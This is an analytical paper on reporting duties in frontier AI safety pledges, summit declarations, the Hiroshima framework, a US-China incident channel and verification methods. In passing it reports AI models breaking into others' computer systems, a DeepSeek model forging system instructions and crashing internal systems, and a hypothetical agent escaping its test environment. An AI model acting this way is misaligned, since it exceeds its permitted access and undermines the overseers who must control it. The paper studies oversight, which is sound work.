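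Anthropic's new policy promised less action in one respect but more reporting, since it is built around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The index also suggests that reporting has not declined. Five of the nine companies filled in the institute's survey in 2026, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there had been little or no interest when the surveys began. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not fill it in.

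The non-reporters probably did little to cause Anthropic's retreat. Anthropic's condition about a competitor's lead resembles the aid donors' complaint about unequal burdens, but its closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, which signed the same pledges on the same days and also publish frameworks. Anthropic would have had almost the same reason to drop its promise if Zhipu and Mistral had never signed anything.

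Competitors such as DeepSeek and xAI probably do make it harder for other companies to pause, but they exert that pressure by building good models, whether or not they sign a pledge. DeepSeek competes without having signed the Seoul commitments. Blaming the pledge's wider membership assumes that incumbents would have kept their promises if the non-reporting companies had stayed outside it. The sequence of events suggests otherwise. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025 there were 12, so several incumbents wrote down their thresholds and halting conditions after Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had signed, and while both were publishing nothing. If non-reporting by some signatories discouraged others from reporting, one would expect to see that effect in this period.

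Commercial rivalry among the leading companies is a simpler explanation for the retreat. The non-reporting signers may still have made it less embarrassing, because a company that weakens its framework looks good beside one that has none.

### Six American companies and their auditors

The September 2026 accord, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a useful comparison because it involved no Chinese, European or Emirati company. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that other executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, came to the White House meeting but did not sign. If non-reporting newcomers were the main cause of weak terms, these six companies, nearly all of which had made more detailed promises before, should have been able to agree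 on firm terms.

They agreed on four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee all this. The accord specifically mentions that models should not break into other people's computer systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents.

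The accord's wording is weak. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by someone who worked on binding security agreements with companies for the US government. It points out that the signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, while the word "will" appears in a promise to meet regularly. It also finds the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. This reading is slightly too harsh, since the accord ends by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this", though that sentence doesn't clarify what "this" requires.

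The external auditor is the one real advance over the 2023 and Seoul pledges, neither of which provided for any outside check on what companies reported. In the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee is to "receive reports" from the internal and external auditors, and no other recipient is named. The other signers, the government and the public have no right to see the external auditor's report, so a company can keep findings of serious faults to itself.

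Even if the reports became public, they would be hard to compare. The accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two clean reports might rest on different tests. As with Responsible Care's certification, an auditor could also check the wrong thing.

The Trump administration has since added some deadlines. A task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, met the signers on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim" to have its board committee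 meet to review compliance. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that these deadlines have been described as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

The score stays at 1 because none of these dates is for a report to outsiders. The announcement due on 31 December comes closest. Outsiders will learn from it how a company intends to set up its controls, but not whether they work.

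Some information may reach the government by another route. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, one member of the task force is to develop ways for companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards. Trump also signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the testing framework was confidential and neither side had to publish the results or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model. A developer can cooperate fully with both arrangements and still be a non-reporter.

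Only five of the six signers had joined the earlier White House pledge, so the comparison with 2023 is imperfect. The sixth, xAI, was also one of the companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey. The host is a more likely cause of the vague text than a desire to get Elon Musk's signature. There is no public evidence that the drafters weakened the text for Musk, and xAI had already agreed to stronger terms at Seoul and published a framework. Trump had resisted new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so his administration had little reason to want a reporting clause that might show regulation was necessary. The Biden administration, by contrast, had wanted its commitments to last until regulation replaced them.

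### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with technology executives in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, published them on 4 December. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop them.

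One of the ten principles is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", but it does not commit any company to disclosing specific information to a specific recipient. The document also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the principles have no enforcement and no reporting requirement, so they score 0. Grading them may be unfair, since the foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and a statement of values can be useful without a reporting clause.

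Accounts differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse calls them signatories, while Freedom Bunker says they helped draft the principles and agreed to them but never formally signed. The difference doesn't affect reporting, because signing added no duty to report. Most of the companies named in these accounts had already joined the 2023 pledge, so secretive newcomers don't explain the accord's weakness or the blank in the last column of the table.

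The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who attended the launch, hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a more formal global AI agreement, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. China belongs to the G20, so his negotiators may have to choose between China's signature and a reporting clause, as South Korea's negotiators did at Busan.

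## Reporting terms in the AI summits and other international AI texts

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and each ended with a joint text. The number of countries behind the text grew from 28 at the first summit to 90 at the fourth. Over the same period, governments went from warning of catastrophic harm to not mentioning severe risks at all. The texts seem to have become shallower as more countries joined, but they did not lose a reporting duty, because governments did not promise to report to one another in any of the main texts.

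### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main government texts. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) is a short statement by the leaders of ten countries and the EU. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

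Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris. For the New Delhi summit of February 2026, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for rural development.

The table uses the Seoul ministers' statement because it covers severe risks in more detail than the leaders' text does.

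| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight | None, only "risks of AI to information integrity" | None, only "potential security aspects" |
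| What developers should disclose | Their plans for dangerous capabilities, with "context-appropriate transparency" | Nothing specific, only "accountability and transparency" | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| What governments must report | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Score on the seven questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bletchley Declaration scores 0 because its signatories only "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent, and each actor can decide what suits its context. The Seoul ministers came closest to a promise between governments when they wrote that, through their AI safety institutes, "we plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate". Under that wording, a government could share nothing and claim that sharing was not appropriate.

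The Seoul ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. This is probably the most substantial item to disappear between the summits, though it was a plan for joint work, not a reporting duty.

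Companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks were due to do so by the Paris summit, so Paris was also the natural occasion to check on them. Governments could have listed which companies had published one, but instead wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris text and none in the New Delhi text. Such counts are crude, but the absence from the New Delhi text seems deliberate. The New Delhi working group on AI safety had "safe" in its name and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration instead has a "Trusted AI Commons", which sounds like the same thing renamed.

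### Which governments were reluctant

The kind of document affected the ambition of the summit texts more than the number of countries did. The ministers' group in Seoul was almost three times the size of the leaders' group and included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, yet only the ministers wrote about weapons and AI that escapes human control. Leaders tend to sign general statements and leave details to ministers. China signed at Bletchley, where governments warned of catastrophic harm, but not in Seoul, where ministers described severe risks in the most detail. Taken alone, this fits the idea that a text can be more ambitious without China, but the comparison between the two Seoul texts is evidence against that explanation.

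The new signatories probably do not explain why the Paris statement left out the severe risks. Paris is still the best case for the argument that wider membership weakens agreements, because the number of countries doubled when the risks were dropped. Of the 58 countries that signed, 21 had also signed the ministers' statement in Seoul and 37 had not. But 22 of those 37 were EU member states, which are unlikely to have objected to a paragraph about biological weapons, since the EU had itself signed in Seoul and had adopted a binding AI law. Another two, China and Brazil, had accepted the warning at Bletchley. The French hosts are unlikely to have given up much to get the signatures of the remaining 13, which included Norway, Uruguay and Monaco.

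The two most conspicuous refusals came from incumbents, Britain and the United States, for different reasons. Singh and colleagues quote Britain's explanation that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and did not "go far enough" on national security. They infer from the vice president's speech that the United States thought governments should talk more about AI's opportunities and that Europe's heavy regulation could impede innovation.

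Other things changed between Seoul and Paris besides the membership. France organised its summit around public interest, sustainability and access to computing, and the United States had a new administration. Either could have led governments to drop the passages on severe risks, even without pressure from new signatories.

The United States and the United Kingdom signed again in New Delhi. They were among the 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. Governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 were therefore willing to endorse a text that left it out.

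The New Delhi wording suits the American position well. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, compared with once in the Paris statement. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI at the summit. India had reason to accommodate him, since a second consecutive summit without the Americans would have looked like a failure. The declaration was a day late, which suggests that negotiators were still bargaining over it, although the delay doesn't show with whom.

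If this reading is right, the least enthusiastic pivotal party set the limit, roughly in line with Underdal's law. But that party was the United States, which had taken part since the first summit.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi text is no clearer about global governance than the Paris one and contains little on national security, so Britain's reasons for refusing to sign in 2025 would also have applied in 2026. Perhaps Britain cared more about staying close to Washington than it admitted in Paris.

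A few countries joined too late to have influenced the declaration. Nolan counted 88 countries and organisations two days after it came out. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, and the ministry's list now has 92 names.

### A smaller group alongside the large one

The organisers of the early summits could go further without everyone's agreement. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome, which China was not part of. According to Singh and colleagues, the countries and companies agreed that governments would lead tests of new models before release.

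The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. They annexed to it the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they supported cooperation "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity". So China could sign the general declaration at Bletchley while a smaller group worked on testing, and the hosts did not have to choose between China's signature and a more demanding text. This arrangement resembles the coalition of the willing that Barder proposed for aid.

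The smaller group then changed course without any newcomers, as the two governments that had done most to start cooperation on safety testing redefined it. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on innovation and national security. Both bodies still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the changes aren't necessarily a retreat from work on severe risks.

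### What companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had also made the Seoul commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as Indian participants.

They made two promises. The first was to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. For example, a company might publish the share of requests in each country that involve writing software, without revealing what any person asked. The second was to improve the testing of models in neglected languages and cultural settings.

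The promise about usage data scores 3 on the seven questions. Each company must publish something, and the public receives it. The promise sets no reporting interval and has no provision for checking reports or penalizing companies that don't publish. It also gets no point for content, because a company can choose which statistics to publish and could include only flattering ones. Accounts differ on how the data will be published. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* describes a platform for the participants' data, while Singh and colleagues describe companies publishing their own findings.

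The promise about languages scores 0 because, as Nolan and Singh and colleagues describe it, companies must improve their tests but need not publish the results. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, 2026) call the promise "a massive step forward" but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and independent researchers to be able to run their own tests without facing legal threats.

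Both promises also require fairly little change from some signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies in 2025 on how people use their systems. Sarvam builds models for India's many languages, which ORF America describes as a market opportunity, so Sarvam would probably have tested its models in Hindi or Tamil anyway.

### Weaker reporting or a different subject?

The New Delhi pledge left the Seoul commitments unchanged. Anthropic, for instance, is now committed to publishing a safety framework under the Seoul commitments and usage statistics under the New Delhi pledge. This counts as a change of subject rather than textual dilution, because no existing term became weaker.

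The new promise is better than the Seoul one in one respect, because usage statistics describe what has happened rather than what a company plans to do. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomes the use of such data and links it to standardised monitoring, which would let governments and researchers test and improve AI systems. But the company promise has no common format, and the governments' declaration doesn't mention usage data or use the word "transparency".

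Usage statistics can't replace information about severe risks. If a company reports that 5% of its users ask medical questions, a health ministry may learn something valuable about demand, but it won't learn whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or whether the company would notice.

Changing a summit's subject can also indirectly weaken an old promise. The summits gave the Seoul companies a date on which journalists and ministers might ask for their frameworks. If ministers spend the next summit asking about languages and jobs, a company without a framework has less to fear, even though its promise has not changed. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in New Delhi had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not reflect this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who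 has long warned about advanced AI, was more positive. He thought any commitments at all were a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

### The countries left out earlier

Singh and colleagues defend the wider agenda because it addresses questions the first summits neglected. Most countries do not build frontier models and will have to buy or borrow them. They want to know whether AI will work for their farmers, patients and courts, who controls the computing power, and whether rules written by the leading developers will preserve those developers' advantage. According to Nolan, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Singh and colleagues note that India generates nearly a fifth of the world's data but has only around 3% of global data centre capacity.

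Language testing shows how this agenda can serve safety. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most of the West. Bhatia and colleagues point out that a company could translate an English health test into an Indian language and still fail to cover the questions Indian patients ask about the disease. A model could then pass the test and still give those patients bad advice. For a country like India, a report on multilingual performance may be more useful than a long framework about catastrophic risk.

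The needs of poorer countries explain why the later declarations added subjects, but not why they dropped severe risks. The Bletchley declaration already had passages on the digital divide and on help for developing countries. The Seoul ministerial statement, which ministers from India, Kenya and Rwanda signed, has a whole section on inclusivity and also covers biological weapons and thresholds, so one text can address both inclusion and severe risks. The preferences of the hosts and the United States are a more likely explanation for the omission.

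### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of seven rich democracies adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Leaders at the Seoul summit promised to keep supporting its practical use. In February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code.

A developer that wants to take part fills in a seven-section questionnaire. Its answers describe, among other things, how it identifies and tests for risks, secures its models, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers on its website but does not verify them.

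| Question | New Delhi, usage data | New Delhi, languages | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Each signatory | No duty to report | Whoever volunteers |
| On what? | Statistics of its choice | Nothing | A fixed questionnaire |
| How often? | No interval | No interval | No firm duty to update |
| To whom? | The public | Nobody | The OECD |
| Is it public? | Yes | No such duty | Yes |
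| Who checks it? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows from silence? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Score | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The two scores of 3 have different causes. The New Delhi companies have promised to publish but can choose the subject. Under the Hiroshima framework, no developer has to answer, but all who do get the same questions, so readers can compare their answers. A shared set of questions is probably more useful to outsiders than a promise to publish, if the important developers answer.

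Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with telecommunications companies such as Japan's NTT and Canada's Telus. As with the arms register, the total matters less than who is missing. Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers did not report.

The OECD did not cut the questionnaire to attract the absentees, and willing developers went ahead without them, much as the donors who published aid data did. Government support also widened before reporting began, which reverses the usual order. About fifty governments joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a group of supporters, in 2024, and the reporting framework came the following year. But this is only weak evidence against the argument that widening participation weakens reporting terms, because supporting the process did not oblige any of those governments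 to report.

More participants from rich democracies would not make up for the absence of Chinese companies from the framework. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and its companies have little reason to answer a questionnaire that their government had no part in writing. An unanswered questionnaire also gives no information to a government that needs to know quickly what has gone wrong in another country.

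### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began to address this need directly in 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

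As at Busan, the two sides differed over terminology. In the American account, both governments had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

The channel could become a way for governments to report to each other on AI, which the four summits never produced. The United States and China agreed to it even though the United States opposes global governance of AI and China has resisted outside scrutiny of its climate policy and its aid. Both seem more willing to share information with one rival than with ninety countries.

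Governments have a practical reason to tell each other about AI incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's network during a test. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government and retaliate. Both countries would be safer if Washington quickly told Beijing what had happened. Most reporting duties in aid and climate agreements offer the reporting country no such immediate benefit, which may be why governments so often need pressure or money to meet them.

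A missed notification is harder to detect than a missed yearly report. When a country fails to send its annual emissions inventory, everyone can see that it is missing. But if no message arrives about an AI incident, there may have been no incident, the government may have kept quiet, or it may not know, because it can only pass on what its companies tell it. The American task force that deals with the White House accord is still working out how companies should notify Washington of breaches and hacks.

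The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon they must send a message about one. An agent leaving its test environment for ten minutes without doing damage might count under one definition but not another. Under the September arrangement, their next exchange was due by November 2026.

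## How a frontier AI pledge could admit developers that do not disclose

A pledge that leaves out a capable developer provides no information about that developer's models. If the organisers let the developer join on its own terms, other companies may stop publishing the reports they publish now. Which loss is larger depends on how much of the risk comes from that developer and on what the other members do once it has joined.

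### Coverage under three pledges

To compare the options, assume that the incumbents' models account for 70% of the risk from frontier AI and the outsiders' models for 30%. Assume also that strong reporting reveals a breach of the pledge 60% of the time and weak reporting 20% of the time. Coverage is each group's share of the risk multiplied by its chance of detection.

| Pledge | Incumbents | Outsiders | Coverage |
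|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and strong | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Not members | 0.42 |
| Broad and weak | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Tiered | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.48 |

The broad, weak pledge covers 0.20 of the risk, however that risk is divided among developers. If developers outside the narrow pledge carry a share $r$ of the risk, the narrow pledge covers $0.6(1-r)$, so the broad pledge covers more only when $r$ is greater than two thirds.

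Nobody knows what share of the risk outsiders carry. Roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, build on Chinese ones (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). That is just over two thirds, but it measures popularity, since a Chinese model adapted to translate recipes counts as much as one adapted for hacking. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States still has the advantage in AI, although China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If he is right, outsiders probably carry less than two thirds of the risk for now.

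The tiered pledge ranks first only because the table is based on the assumption that incumbents keep reporting as before. Its lead over the narrow pledge is 0.06. If incumbents that carry 10% of total risk stop reporting, coverage falls by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and the lead is gone. If they drop to the lower tier instead, it takes 15% of total risk to cancel the lead, because their weak reports still add some coverage. A single large developer could plausibly carry that share. If every incumbent drops to the lower tier, the tiered pledge becomes the same as the broad weak one, with a coverage of 0.20.

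Incumbents don't always react this way. Several companies published their first safety frameworks while other Seoul signers were publishing nothing. But with a lead this small, a tiered pledge needs some protection against incumbents retreating, and there needs to be a good reason to expect more from the newcomers later.

### Tiers with dated steps upward

The simplest design lets a newcomer start with light duties and sets dates for heavier ones. The steps below are hypothetical, and the detection rates are again assumptions.

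| From | Newcomers' duty | Chance of revealing a breach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Publish a list of the dangerous abilities they test for | 20% | 0.48 |
| 2028 | Publish the test results for each new model | 40% | 0.54 |
| 2029 | The same terms as incumbents | 60% | 0.60 |

The second step is plausible for Chinese developers, because some were already doing something like it without a pledge. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* cites the consultancy Concordia AI's finding that five of China's ten leading AI firms had reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026.

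A newcomer might gain publicity from signing and then never take the second step. The Busan signatories also left the Southern providers' commitments for later, and nobody ever wrote them. The best protection is to put every step in the original text, so that the newcomer cannot reopen the bargain each year, and to end its membership automatically if it misses a reporting deadline. Removal should be automatic because members would find it hard to vote out a developer whose signature they had worked to get. If the newcomer then leaves, coverage returns to its earlier level of 0.42, as long as the incumbents have kept reporting. The climate rules are gentler and only require a country that uses an easier term to estimate when it will stop needing it.

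Members also need a rule for assigning developers to tiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an audit can establish. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A rule based on how advanced a developer is would be less insulting than one based on nationality, and it would let a small Canadian company report less than OpenAI. However, it would also put a Chinese developer in the upper tier, which such a developer wants to avoid, as soon as its models were good enough. As a compromise, members could base a developer's final tier on its capabilities and set a schedule for reaching it.

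Some delay would be sensible even for willing newcomers, because a deadline set before there are enough competent auditors would mostly produce bad audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors and credible oversight of them.

### Duties that begin once enough others report

A developer that would disclose if its rivals did could sign a conditional promise, such as "Each member shall publish its test results from the date on which developers with 80% of frontier computing power have agreed to do so."

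This directly addresses the fear of carrying a heavier burden than competitors. It also partly recreates the rule behind Gilligan's result, under which one refusal stops the treaty, because a developer that refuses to report could prevent its rivals' disclosures.

That threat works only if the non-reporting developer wants to see its rivals' reports. If it would rather nobody reported, it can get that outcome under a conditional pledge by refusing to report.

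The threshold is also hard to set. Suppose incumbents have 70% of the computing power and three outsiders have 10% each. At 70%, the incumbents trigger the duty by themselves, so the threshold puts no pressure on the outsiders. At 80%, one outsider has to agree, and each will hope that another goes first. At 100%, each outsider has a veto, so the least willing party decides whether the duty takes effect. Applying the threshold would also require knowing how much computing power each developer has, which is the kind of information non-reporters don't disclose.

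The worst version would make existing duties conditional too. If incumbents suspended their current reports until the threshold was met, coverage would fall from 0.42 to zero, possibly for years. Drafters can avoid this by attaching the condition only to new duties. Incumbents would then keep publishing their frameworks regardless. Once enough other developers had promised to publish, for example, test results for models they use only internally, incumbents would publish theirs too.

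Most existing AI proposals use a different kind of condition, based on what a model can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with checkpoints that apply when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that this would give an outsider continuing access during training, which current Chinese rules do not. Rivals cannot block a capability trigger by not disclosing, but the trigger does not help a developer that worries about disclosing alone, so a pledge might need both kinds of condition for different duties.

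### Confidential reports to a regulator or trusted body

Many companies that publish little still report a lot to their own government. The fullest description of what Chinese developers report is Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company usually begins with an "algorithm registration", which is largely a formality. If its product is a chatbot or image generator open to the public, it must then make a second, much harder filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

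For the second filing, the company submits:

- an assessment of its own model's safety
- its agreement with users
- its rules for labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, though it may be stuck repeating this process for a long time.

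The national standard behind the filings, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed types of risk. It also bars companies from collecting training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". By December 2025, neither 01.AI nor MiniMax had published the framework it promised at Seoul, but both helped draft the standard, so they evidently don't object to safety documentation in itself.

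These filings are now routine. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports a total of 346 at the end of March 2025, and AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* reports 988 by 30 June 2026.

Outsiders learn almost nothing from these filings. The list that the CAC began publishing in 2024 gave each model's name, company, region and registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. It contains only successful filings, so nobody abroad can see which models needed five attempts or what was wrong with them.

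Even a full set of the documents would leave large gaps. The lawyers expected officials to focus on the content a model produces, and NDTV reports that no Chinese law requires developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Zhao notes that the rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. It may be unclear whether that includes a company that only releases its model weights for download.

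Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but have no duty to tell the public. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has removed from its website a list of security flaws that one of its models had found, and says that future findings will appear in state databases. But Colville finds some frank admissions in Chinese technical papers. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed that its model had tried to forge official system instructions and had brought down internal systems.

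A pledge could use confidential filing more deliberately. Each developer would answer a fixed set of questions and send the answers to a joint secretariat or to other members' regulators, who would keep them secret so that the developer would not have to reveal its methods to competitors. Such a clause could still score 6 on the seven questions, since it would lose only the point for publication. But answers sent only to the developer's own regulator would add nothing to the coverage that other members get.

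One worry is that governments keep secrets for their own benefit. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium said on its podcast that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would withhold information about a major AI incident. The American government, meanwhile, may not have much to share. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The planned incident channel between the two countries depends on such reporting rules, and in mid-November the alert thresholds were still unclear, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

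Secrecy is easier to accept when someone other than the reporting country can tell whether the system works. In the tax case, an authority that requests information knows whether it got an answer. An AI secretariat could let members' experts question a developer in private. It could then publish who had filed, who had answered and who had not, though this wouldn't reveal a well-hidden incident.

It is less clear who could run such a body. Delo describes Chinese oversight as split among several agencies, some of which lack technical skills, while many of the best experts work at research institutes with no power to demand access. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money. Delo puts the budget of the US government's main AI testing centre at $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.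 A trusted recipient would probably have to be built first, and neither Beijing nor Washington has shown much interest in paying for one.

### Checks that confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it

Cryptography makes it possible to check some claims without revealing secrets. As Lawfare describes it, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can confirm that the right program ran on the right data.

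Suppose a developer claims that its new model refused 95% of 1,000 requests for help with making a pathogen. A check could go like this:

1. The developer records a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.
2. Both sides agree on the test program.
3. A protected chip runs the test and signs a statement that contains the fingerprint, the program's identity and the score.
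4. A foreign checker confirms the signature without seeing the weights.
5. When the developer releases the model, the checker compares the fingerprints to make sure that it is the model from the test.

The checker learns much less than a published report would contain, but has better reason to believe what it learns. A secretive developer may find this more acceptable than publishing a report.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examine what such checks could do for the two countries. They want to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. Other proposals suggest what each might look like in practice.

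| Approach | A possible form | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors inside AI companies, who can read messages and work logs | Needs consent more than new technology | Work that staff keep out of the logs |
| Proof-based | Cryptographic proof that a given test produced a given score | Limited scale, for less sensitive computations | Whether it was a good test |
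| Infrastructure-based | Chips and data centres that show where they are and how developers use them | Some tools exist, others need a few years of serious work | Chips that nobody has declared |

The readiness column is a rough judgement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reports that protected computing of this kind already works on recent Nvidia chips at limited scale and for less sensitive work, but that highly sensitive computations would need serious investment in data-centre security. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a fairly optimistic assessment that, with serious effort, states could within a few years verify rules on the development and deployment of AI in data centres.

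*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a simple infrastructure check, which verifies a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres away, because even light would need longer for the round trip. The paper rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, and suggests that export controls could be a testing ground for tools that later serve wider agreements. But Chinese officials may not welcome a tool that Americans developed to keep chips out of China, and a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing.

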